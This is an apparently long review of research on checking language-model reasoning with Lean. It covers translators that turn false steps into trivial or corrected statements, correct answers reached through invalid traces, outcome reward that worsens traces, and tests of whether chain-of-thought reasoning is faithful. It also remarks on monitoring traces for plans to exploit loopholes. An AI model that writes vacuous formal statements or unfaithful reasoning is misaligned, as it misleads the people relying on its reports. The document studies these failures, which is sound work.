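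This design needs no human-written Lean statements to compare against. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translation must be wrong. The opposite failure, called error induction, is a false translation of a correct step, as in Herald's case. The study's examples show several ways for a false step to become provable:

| Translator | False step | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 |
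| GPT-5.2 | A line segment has length 12 (it is 13) | 12 = 12 |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, for natural numbers n |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, with itself as an assumption |

Only StepFun corrected the mistake. The other three made the statement trivial. In Qwen Plus's version, division of natural numbers rounds down, so both fractions are 0 for every n. This is hard to notice because the formula looks exactly like the one in the text.

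Goedel had the worst results on the harder problems, and they got worse when Cornish and colleagues repeated the test with simpler changes made by a fixed set of rules. The share of false steps it turned into provable statements on those problems rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The researchers suspect that it detects such simple errors more easily.

FaithformBench gives a minimum rate of failure, because its prover, a 7-billion-parameter model with two attempts per statement, probably missed some failures. A translator could also get a perfect score by writing 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. A good score is therefore much weaker evidence for a translator than a bad score is against it.

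### Attempts to stop translators from correcting

#### Tell the model to keep the mistake

The general-purpose models in FaithformBench were given the instruction "Do NOT correct the user's mathematical statements", along with sample translations that left false sums false. This may partly explain why they did better than the specialised translators, although they are also much larger. The instruction was not enough, since GPT-5.2, Qwen Plus and Claude Opus 4.7 produced three of the four examples above.

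*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) uses a longer prompt that forbids weakening a claim, adding assumptions or choosing definitions that make it trivial. If the model can't prove a faithful version of the claim, it should leave the proof open with the placeholder `sorry` and report the problem. In the prompt's words, "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." This is sensible because it gives the model an acceptable way to fail.

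#### Hide the trace while extracting the problem

A translator that has read a faulty trace may leave out the condition that the trace violates. VeryTrace therefore uses one model to list the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the trace. A second model then translates the trace using this list.

The evidence for this separation is modest. The system solved 90.0% of 30 competition problems with it and 86.7% when one model did both jobs, a difference of one problem. The separation helped more on robot planning (94.7% against 88.4%) and slightly lowered the score on family relationships. It is also incomplete, because the second model is prompted to add any further assumptions it finds in the trace, which can let a false assumption into the list.

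#### Compare the translation with the original

FaithSieve has a language model score how well the Lean statement preserves the step's assumptions (P), its conclusion (C) and its overall meaning (H). All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and the total is:

S = √(P · C) · H

Multiplying the scores stops a good match in one part from making up for a bad one elsewhere. If the assumptions match perfectly but the conclusion scores only 0.25, the total can't exceed 0.5. The system sends a statement that scores too low back for revision, and discards that statement's Lean result if revision fails.

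Two human experts reviewed 135 of these statements. The gate had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Six of those 13 were vacuous or trivial. The gate still seems worth having. When Wang and colleagues disabled or loosened it, the system found the exact first error, or correctly found none, in 70.9% of olympiad proofs, down from 81.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% without Lean, so using formal evidence from unfiltered translations gave worse results than using no formal evidence.

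#### Plant an error

A reader can also adapt the FaithformBench method to test a translator before relying on it. The reader changes a sign or a number in a step known to be correct, then translates both versions. If both translations are provable, the translator has failed to preserve the mistake. The test takes only a few minutes and can use the kind of mathematics the reader cares about. Passing a few such tests doesn't show that the next translation is right, so the reader should still compare important statements with the text.

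### How well step checking finds errors

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs that GPT-4o had written without being asked to make mistakes. Mathematics PhD students marked the first error in each proof. The table compares FaithSieve running on GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof once.

| | GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Exact result, 350 olympiad proofs | 72.3% | 81.4% |
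| Correct olympiad proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
| Flawed olympiad proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| Exact result, 200 university proofs | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct university proofs rejected | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Flawed university proofs accepted | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve mostly reduced false alarms and located errors more precisely, but it didn't reduce the number of flawed proofs accepted as correct. For most of the 65 olympiad proofs it still misjudged, it detected that the proof was flawed but flagged the wrong step.

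Some failures start before Lean is involved. In an audit of 50 proofs, the splitting stage preserved the first error in only 43. A verdict of "correct" is also much weaker than a Lean proof of every step, because Lean never checks most steps. If the system finds no reliable evidence of an error, a language model makes the final decision.

FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens as a single reading, but extra computing alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On 200 reasoning problems with a smaller model, FaithSieve got 61.0% exactly right, while a majority vote over 241 separate readings got 51.0% with about the same amount of computing.

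VeryTrace's checker did reasonably well on school-level word problems, where it accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. For the other results, Zhong and colleagues let the model revise its reasoning after each failed check, up to five times, and counted correct final answers rather than the checker's errors. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking went from 25 to 27 correct answers on the 30 competition problems, and from 60.3% to 89.3% on robot planning. These gains are useful, but a correct answer after revision doesn't show that the revised reasoning is valid.

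VeryTrace's mechanical checks appear to help on problems that require calculation. On the competition problems, a program handled 80.7% of the checks on computations, and replacing the mechanical checks with a language model lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 83.3%. On problems about family relationships, a program handled only 2.8% of the checks on computations, and VeryTrace did no better than a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer.

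#### Steps that Lean can't yet express

Research mathematics often uses definitions that no Lean library contains. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. It can compare the result with the original and fix any differences. It then checks each module separately.

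By an earlier result in one olympiad proof, a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if all nonzero members of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. Putting the premise and the argument side by side made the error easier to spot.

On 16 research-level proofs, a single run of the method found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% when the same model read the whole proof. About three quarters of the errors each method reported were real. But on 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors, even after eight runs with a smaller model. Barkallah and colleagues present the method as an alternative when full formalisation isn't feasible, and it doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

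### Which parts of a long trace to check

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) relies on the familiar principle that a chain of reasoning is correct exactly when every step is correct. This works for a finished proof, but not for a trace in which a model tries an idea and drops it. Suppose a model had noticed the false factorisation itself, with p(x) standing for x³ − x² − x + 1:

| Step | Text | Depends on | In the final argument? |
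|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perhaps p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² | Nothing | No |
| 2 | At x = 0 the sides are 1 and −1, so step 1 is wrong | Step 1 | No |
| 3 | p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) | Nothing | Yes |
| 4 | (x − 1)² is never negative | Nothing | Yes |
| 5 | x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1 | Nothing | Yes |
| 6 | So p(x) is nonnegative when x ≥ −1 | Steps 3, 4 and 5 | Yes |

A checker that tests every line would reject this trace because of step 1, even though the final argument is sound. A better method starts from the conclusion and works backwards through the dependencies. Step 6 depends on steps 3, 4 and 5, so these four steps need checking.

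A withdrawn claim needs more care if the model used it before correcting it. If the model later stated that −1 is a double root of p, that step would still depend on the false factorisation, despite the correction in step 2. The reader should mark step 1 as withdrawn and look for anything in the final argument that still uses it. A guess leaves a gap in the final argument only if the argument uses it and the model never proves it.

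Suppositions and rejected cases are different from abandoned attempts. When a proof supposes something to derive a contradiction, the supposition may be false, but the steps that follow from it must be valid. When a proof by cases rules out a case as impossible, the conclusion depends on that reasoning, so the reader has to check it. If the model dropped an approach because it was getting too complicated, the conclusion usually doesn't depend on it, and the reader can skip it.

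Language models can do a first pass of the marking. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels steps as proposing an idea, deducing something, verifying it or backtracking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has a language model list the numbers of the steps where the reasoning model abandons or corrects an idea, with a reason for each. The labels in *AbductionBench* (2026) are probably the most useful, because they separate mistakes that the model noticed and corrected from contradictions that it never resolved. They also distinguish backtracking from ordinary elimination of possibilities. A wrong label could still let a bad step go unchecked, so the reader should confirm that nothing in the final argument depends on a step marked as abandoned.

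Another option is to have the model write its final argument in a form that can be checked. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model first thinks freely and then writes a list of small inferences, each with a number, its dependencies, a conclusion in Lean's notation and the rule it uses. This avoids most of the translation problem. However, the paper overstates the benefit when it describes the format as making the model's decision process transparent, because the check covers only the list and not the thinking before it.

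There is little evidence yet on how well these systems handle long, untidy traces. FaithSieve's test proofs came as numbered steps, VeryTrace has the model follow a fixed format, and the solutions in FaithformBench contain about 11 checkable steps on average. Checking also uses many tokens. FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, and its olympiad proofs had about 16 small steps each. At that rate, a trace with 1,000 steps would take roughly 8 million tokens, so it makes sense to find the final argument before checking anything.

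A developer who monitors the trace for signs of cheating should read the abandoned attempts as well, because a plan to exploit a loophole may appear only there.

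## How often correct results come with invalid reasoning

Checking each step requires translating prose into formal language, and translation errors make it hard to tell how often the traces themselves are wrong. A few experiments on propositional logic, school arithmetic and mazes avoid this problem by training models to write traces in a fixed format that a program can check directly. In all three tasks, models reached correct results after invalid traces, sometimes in more than half of the cases.

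### Logic traces that Lean can replay

William Tong, Ege Çakar and Cengiz Pehlevan built the PITA dataset for their paper *Boule or Baguette?*. It contains over 23 million statements of propositional logic, each with a trace made of Lean tactics. The trace records a search that tries possible proof steps in a fixed order and backtracks from dead ends. The trace ends with the label "provable" if a branch succeeds and "not provable" if they all fail.

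Tong and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models to write such traces. The model also writes the goal that remains after each tactic, which Lean would normally supply, so a trace can contain convincing Lean output that Lean never produced. In one test, the statement was `(True ∨ p1) ∧ (p2 → p2) → p3`. It isn't provable, because the part before the last arrow always holds and p3 may be false. The model wrote:

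```
intro h1
have h2 := h1.left
have h3 := h1.right
apply False.elim h2
```

The first three tactics are fine, and after them `h2` states `True ∨ p1`. `False.elim` proves any goal from a contradiction, but `h2` isn't a contradiction, so Lean rejects the last line. The model still wrote that the proof was complete and labelled the statement provable.

The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones. Tong and colleagues replayed 100 traces from each of four families of statements in Lean, using two standards:

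- In an **executable trace**, Lean accepts every tactic, including those in abandoned branches, and the goals that the model wrote agree with Lean's.
- In a **valid proof**, the tactics that remain after backtracking prove the theorem.

A correct executable trace must also end in a valid proof or in a correct "not provable".

| Family | Correct labels out of 100 | Share of these with a correct executable trace | Valid proofs among "provable" labels |
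|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | 86 | 83.7% | 19 of 29 |
| Implication only | 59 | 39.0% | 1 of 37 |
| Finding p in a list of alternatives | 95 | 90.5% | 32 of 32 |
| Pigeonhole problems | 48 | 62.5% | 0 of 15 |

A trace with an error in a discarded branch fails to run cleanly, but it can still contain a valid proof. A trace can also run without a fault and not prove the theorem. The published figures imply that this happened in four pigeonhole traces, where the model correctly answered "provable" but presumably stopped too early to complete the proof.

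About 99% of the training statements in the implication family were provable, but only 14.3% of the longer ones were. Most of the 37 "provable" labels in that family were therefore probably wrong, and nobody could have proved those statements. The other 36 cases are mainly evidence that the label was unreliable.

All 52 valid proofs necessarily came with the right label, since a statement with a valid proof is provable. A correct "not provable" label has weaker support, because the replay shows that each tactic runs but not that the model tried every option. All 30 correct executable traces for pigeonhole problems ended in "not provable".

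#### When traces helped

Tong and colleagues also trained models to give the label without first writing a trace. The table shows average accuracy on the longer statements for models with 32 billion parameters, except on the pigeonhole problems, where the models have 7 billion.

| Family | Label only | With a trace | Trace never reached a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
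| Implication only | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Finding p in a list | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Traces helped on the two families with many different statements and mostly short proofs. They hurt on the two narrower families, especially on pigeonhole problems, whose proofs are very long. Half of those traces reached the model's length limit.

Traces didn't improve accuracy more where their reasoning was more often valid. They more than doubled accuracy on the implication family, although most of the traces behind correct labels failed the replay. On the list problems, they slightly lowered accuracy, although nearly all of those behind correct labels passed. This comparison is rough because the replay used smaller models and only one trained model per family.

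### School mathematics with a known solution

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of school word problems. A typical problem gives the number of backpacks in each classroom and of items in each backpack, and asks for a total. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that results wrap round to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 = 16. The generator knows which quantities each quantity depends on, so a program can check that:

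1. every symbol in the trace has an earlier definition;
2. each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes;
3. the arithmetic is right;
4. the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

#### One trace through the checker

One problem asks how many items of stationery a school called Eastside has. The table shows the main steps of the model's trace, in order and in plainer words.

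| Step in the trace | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Casual backpacks per sociology lab = 15 | Passes |
| Athletic backpacks per administration classroom = 2 × (0 − 0) = 0 | Passes |
| Sociology labs at Eastside = 2 + 15 = 17 | Passes |
| Document boxes per athletic backpack = sociology labs at Eastside = 17 | Fails: the problem says it equals the number of classrooms at another school, which is 0 |
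| Stationery per casual backpack = 0 | Passes |
| Stationery per administration classroom = athletic backpacks × stationery per *casual* backpack = 0 × 0 = 0 | Fails: the second factor should be stationery per *athletic* backpack |
| Stationery per sociology lab = 15 × 0 = 0 | Passes |
| Stationery at Eastside = 17 × 0 + 4 × 0 = 0 | Passes, and the answer is correct |

Neither mistake changes the answer. The trace never uses the 17 document boxes again, and the wrong factor in the second mistake is multiplied by 0 because there are no athletic backpacks. The correct factor, 21, would also give 0. Every equation in the trace is arithmetically correct, so a reader has to compare the steps with the problem to find either mistake.

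#### How the rate changes with difficulty

Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces for problems that need up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
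| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Training for twice as long made little difference. At the hardest level, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had an invalid trace, for these reasons:

| Fault | Traces |
|---|---|
| The trace doesn't parse, for example because it uses an undefined symbol | 352 |
| A step uses the wrong quantity but gets the right value | 234 |
| A step gets a wrong value, which the trace later multiplies by zero | 119 |
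| A wrong value reaches the last step, but the answer is still right | 20 |
| A wrong value plays no further part | 4 |
| Other faults | 21 |

The 31.6% therefore reflects a strict standard. The largest group includes slips such as writing U for u, which a human reader would forgive. In the next group, the step has the right value for the wrong reason, and a proof assistant could prove the resulting equation. In 143 traces, or 6% of the correct answers, a step with the wrong inputs led to a wrong value, which is still a lot for a model trained only on valid traces.

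The checker is also lenient in that it doesn't test how a step combines its quantities. One trace it marks valid multiplies the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The trace uses the right six quantities but gets the wrong answer.

Multiplication by zero makes lucky answers unusually common in these problems. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%.

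#### Training on traces that make no sense

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. For the swapped model, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. For the shuffled models, they took a share of the sentences at the start of each trace and shuffled all their words and symbols. None of these models wrote a valid trace. The table gives the share of correct answers.

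| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

One question for the swapped model was about a shark that has as many of one bone as a bass has of another. Both numbers are 11. The model wrote a trace about canned peas and canned broth, with every quantity equal to 0, and then answered 11. It evidently solved the problem without using the trace.

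The model with swapped traces did slightly worse than the model with no trace, and both fell to about the level of always answering 0 on the hardest problems. But with the first 30% of the trace's sentences shuffled, the model got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 24.7% without a trace. A trace can therefore help a model a great deal without being a valid derivation, though the shuffled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was readable.

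Even a trace without unnecessary calculations may reflect the training data more than planning. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence that the models plan. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculate every quantity, and only 40.2% of its traces for 15-operation problems omitted all unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

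### Maze traces and outcome reward

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly takes the cell with the smallest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal. The trace records each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes with. A program replays these operations and rejects the trace if one is impossible, such as entering a wall, or if the search leads to a different path from the one the model gave. It doesn't check that the model always took the best cell.

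A model trained on loop-free mazes solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of its correct paths had a valid trace. A model trained on mazes with loops solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths had a valid trace. Valid traces were again less common on harder problems. In a separate test on loop-free mazes, 87.9% of correct paths had a valid trace within the training range, compared with 51.8% on the mazes with the longest searches.

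Swapped traces did much better on mazes than in school mathematics. On loop-free mazes, the swapped model solved 83.3%, while a model trained without traces solved 10.0%. On mazes with loops, the swapped model solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because harder iGSM problems need a longer chain of dependent calculations, whereas the maze tests changed the layout of a grid of fixed size. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it.

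Valmeekam and colleagues then continued the training with an outcome reward for correct paths, much like the reward for accepted proofs.

| Mazes | Correct paths, before → after | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| With loops | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |

So outcome reward doesn't always damage the trace, but it can make a model much more accurate while its traces get much worse.

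### The case against reading traces as thought

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop calling these texts reasoning or thinking. Several of the same people worked on the maze and school-mathematics experiments, so the paper isn't independent support for those results.

Their argument starts from outcome reward, which doesn't depend on whether the trace is sound. Models also learn from human writing, so a phrase such as "aha" or "wait a minute" may only imitate how people write when they work something out. The resemblance can mislead readers. In one of the group's studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it when they saw the trace or a summary of it, even if the answer was wrong.

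Kambhampati and colleagues therefore advise verifying the solution itself and ignoring how convincing the trace sounds. A proof assistant does this verification for theorems.

They also recommend that researchers stop looking for meaning in traces, which goes further than the evidence. The maze results suggest that meaningless traces can work as well as correct ones. In school mathematics, however, the model trained on valid traces solved 58.0% of the hardest problems and the model trained on swapped traces solved 17.4%, so the content mattered. Puduppully and colleagues themselves reject the conclusion that "chain-of-thought does not matter".

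An invalid trace may also be faithful. The model that gave 17 as the number of document boxes may really have copied the number of sociology labs, in which case the trace accurately records a mistake. None of these experiments measured the model's internal computation, so they don't show whether it copied the number.

Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls and their results from their argument because these have a meaning outside the model. On this view, Lean's error messages in a prover's trace are meaningful even if the prose between them is not.

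### Larger models

No program can check the free-form traces of large models in this way, so the evidence about them comes from human experts and other models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These solutions are tidier than raw traces because the models were asked to write them as numbered steps. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error.

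That count includes false claims in approaches that the solution later drops, so some of the errors may not affect the final argument. The count is also somewhat uncertain. Physicists reviewed 174 of the solutions, and a debate between two language models covered all of them. For those 174, the two reviews agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time.

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the errors. Telling them the correct answer helped them catch errors behind wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped with errors behind correct ones. When the models were given a false "correct answer" that contradicted a sound solution, they rejected sound solutions 58 percentage points more often, usually blaming a step in the middle. Knowing that Lean accepted a proof could easily bias a judge in a similar way, so it makes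 sense to withhold Lean's verdict from a model reviewing the trace.

Estimates that rely on automatic scoring vary a lot. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It counts any trace that scores below 0.8 as flawed, so these percentages depend on that cut-off. In *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, an expert confirmed only 7 of the 15 errors that a model judge had reported in correct answers.

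Many errors in long traces are in parts that the answer doesn't use. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that over 80% of the erroneous steps in traces from the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 led to no conclusion. Two models used as annotators labeled 89.3% and 89.7% of errors as unused, but their labels differed on how often the remaining errors led to a wrong answer. A trace with many errors can therefore still contain a sound final argument.

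A model's check of its own work is weak evidence that a step is right. *ARBOR* (2026) examines long traces from three kinds of problem. When a model checked a step that could not lead to a solution, it approved the step in 57% of cases on number puzzles, 89% on logic puzzles and 49% on planning problems.

### What carries over to theorem provers

An accepted proof is much stronger evidence than a correct label. A model that guesses between "provable" and "not provable" will often be right, but it has almost no chance of guessing a long proof. A model can also give a correct label without any argument, whereas an accepted proof is itself a complete valid argument.

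Lin, Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence from 630 competition problems with numerical answers. When Lean accepted a proof of a candidate answer, the answer was wrong in 0.7% to 1.2% of cases, because of mistakes in the formal statement. For the weakest model they tested, the most common of eight answers was right 52.9% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Lean is more likely to accept proofs for easier problems. But using the accepted answer where there was one, and the most common answer otherwise, raised that model's accuracy to as much as 59.8%.

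How far a valid proof supports the trace depends on whether the proof is part of it. In PITA it is, so Lean checks that part of the trace. A typical prover writes its trace in prose and the proof afterwards. The maze experiments are closer to this second case, because anyone can check a path without looking at the search that came before it. Many correct paths in those experiments had invalid traces, so there is no reason to expect an accepted proof to guarantee that the prose before it is valid.

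In school mathematics, a wrong step can still lead to the right answer, but this mostly can't happen in a proof that Lean checks. Lean would reject a proof that used the wrong number of document boxes, even if the error didn't change the final answer. The model's written reasoning can still contain such an error, especially when a tactic redoes the calculation.

A prover's traces probably also become less reliable as problems get harder. In both experiments that varied difficulty, this happened as the problems moved beyond the training range, even when the result was correct. A prover's trace for a research problem may therefore deserve less trust than its trace for a routine exercise. The percentages come from small or fine-tuned models that imitated traces in a rigid format, so they don't carry over to a large model writing freely, which may do better or worse.

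The effect of outcome reward is harder to predict. Most provers train with it, and the mazes with loops show that traces can get worse under it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues instead that it encourages correct reasoning. Its evidence depends on an 8-billion-parameter model that judges each trace three times. The paper calculates how quickly repeated judging removes errors by assuming that the three judgments are independent, but a model can miss the same mistake every time.

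#### Audits of current provers

The most useful figure would be the share of a current prover's accepted proofs that follow an invalid reasoning trace, but nobody appears to have published it. Existing audits mostly examine the formal output. For example, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) lists the axioms that every successful proof from small versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover depends on. It finds no hidden `sorry` but doesn't examine the traces.

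Studies of failed proofs compare the formal proof with the model's earlier reasoning. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of advanced algebra, classifies inconsistencies between them as "misalignment" errors. *MathAdv* (2026) describes many proofs that begin with a reasonable mathematical idea but fail because of a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a theorem that the model invented. A rejected proof is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning before it was wrong.

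The closest evidence on accepted proofs comes from a comparison in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. The researchers trained a model to write a trace in prose and then a complete Lean proof. Only 4.35% of attempts earned the reward on the harder of two sets of logic problems. The proofs that compiled were mostly a single tactic, such as `simp`, and had little in common with the trace.

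## Testing whether the proof depended on the written reasoning

A model sometimes writes a page of reasoning and then proves the theorem with `simp` alone, in which case the proof probably had little to do with the reasoning. But even a close match between the two is weak evidence that the proof depended on the reasoning, because a model can write a valid derivation and then a proof it has memorised.

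Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model's reasoning may not cause its answer, even though the model writes the reasoning first. To find out whether a proof depended on the written reasoning, a tester has to change the reasoning and see whether the proof changes too, because closer reading won't show this.

### How to change a trace

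Lanham and colleagues proposed four changes and illustrated them with the question of what 5! equals (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120).

| Change | Example | What it suggests if the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate the trace | Stop after "5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" | The model didn't need the later steps |
| Add a mistake | Give the product as 100 | The model didn't use that step, or corrected it |
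| Paraphrase | Write "times" for "×" | The exact wording doesn't matter |
| Replace it with filler | Write only dots | The model didn't need the content |

A tester can also delete a theorem prover's trace or replace it with a trace for another theorem. The prover was trained normally and receives the swapped trace only during the test, unlike the maze and school-mathematics models that were trained on swapped traces.

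Write s for the formal statement, t for the original trace and t′ for the altered one. The effect of the change on the chance of an accepted proof is

P(accepted | s, t) − P(accepted | s, t′)

A tester can't estimate either probability from one proof and has to sample many proofs after each trace. Comparing the lemmas in the accepted proofs also helps, because two traces can lead to the same number of accepted proofs through different arguments.

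These tests require writing text into the model's trace, which outside researchers usually can't do with closed models. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used open models for this reason in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model is proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It finds the factorisation (x − 1)²(x + 1) in its trace, and the proof uses it. Another correct proof writes the polynomial as (x − 1)(x² − 1) and shows that the two factors never have opposite signs when x ≥ −1.

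A tester now samples 100 proofs from each of three imaginary models after each version of the trace. The numbers in this table are invented. The first number in each cell counts the accepted proofs, and the second counts those that use (x − 1)²(x + 1).

| Trace before the proof | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 85 | 90 / 85 | 90 / 85 |
| Paraphrased | 88 / 84 | 91 / 86 | 89 / 83 |
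| Cut off before the factorisation | 52 / 18 | 89 / 84 | 88 / 12 |
| With the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² | 31 / 9 | 90 / 85 | 86 / 10 |
| From another theorem | 44 / 14 | 87 / 82 | 87 / 11 |
| None | 47 / 15 | 90 / 84 | 89 / 12 |

Model A depends on the trace. It proves the theorem about half as often without the factorisation. The paraphrase makes almost no difference, so the meaning matters more than the wording. The model does worse with the false factorisation than with no trace, which suggests that the false line misleads it. These results don't show that the trace contains everything that influenced the proof, or that the model used any step other than the factorisation.

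Model B writes the same proof whatever comes before it, so it doesn't need the trace. It may still have used the original trace, because a model that can produce the proof from either the trace or memory might rely on memory only when the trace is missing. The row with the false factorisation is also ambiguous. Model B may have skipped that line, or it may have silently corrected it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it translated the same false proof into Lean.

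Without the factorisation in the trace, Model C's acceptance rate barely changes, but it nearly always finds a different proof. Because the trace determines which proof the model writes but not whether it succeeds, the tester should look at the proofs as well as Lean's verdicts.

With 100 proofs per row and rates near 90%, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. A real test would also need many theorems, since a model may have memorised the proofs of some theorems but not others.

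Removing part of a real system can also change which theorems it proves while the total stays about the same. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a Lean system of cooperating agents and tests it with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Removing any one of the planning agent, the retrieval agent, the automation or the search tree changed the total by at most two theorems, but each removal lost up to five theorems and gained up to four others. Some of this may be chance, but comparing totals alone would not have shown it.

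### Early results on multiple-choice questions

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for four of the sets. The scores measure how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or added a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without → with a trace | Truncation score | Mistake score |
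|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. But answers that depended on the reasoning were not always more accurate because of it. On the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer without improving accuracy, and on HellaSwag it made the answers worse.

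Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the trace with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of the trace. Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces. The main model tested is old, and its traces usually had only three to six sentences, so these results are now useful mainly for their methods.

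### Altered traces in reasoning models

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on six open models that have 7 to 32 billion parameters and write long traces with backtracking. The multiple-choice questions covered graduate-level science (GPQA) and general facts (MMLU).

In one experiment, researchers inserted a step that relabelled the answer options, so that A became B and so on, or added an error to the option the model had chosen. They counted a model as faithful if it explicitly rejected the step and kept its answer, or if it accepted the step and changed its answer to match. Models were faithful in 45.5% to 58.1% of the science cases and 49.2% to 68.2% of the general facts cases.

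The model QwQ handled the inserted relabelling faithfully in 40.4% of the science cases when it looked like an ordinary next step, and in 68.8% when it looked like the model reconsidering its work. A line that begins by reconsidering earlier work may therefore influence the result more than the lines around it.

In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the trace and checked whether the final answer changed to match. QwQ's answer matched the altered conclusion in only 19.5% of the science cases and 13.4% of the factual ones. Reinforcement learning seems to weaken the link between the written conclusion and the answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, further reinforcement learning lowered the match rate from 40.8% to 29.9% on science cases and from 81.8% to 49.6% on factual ones.

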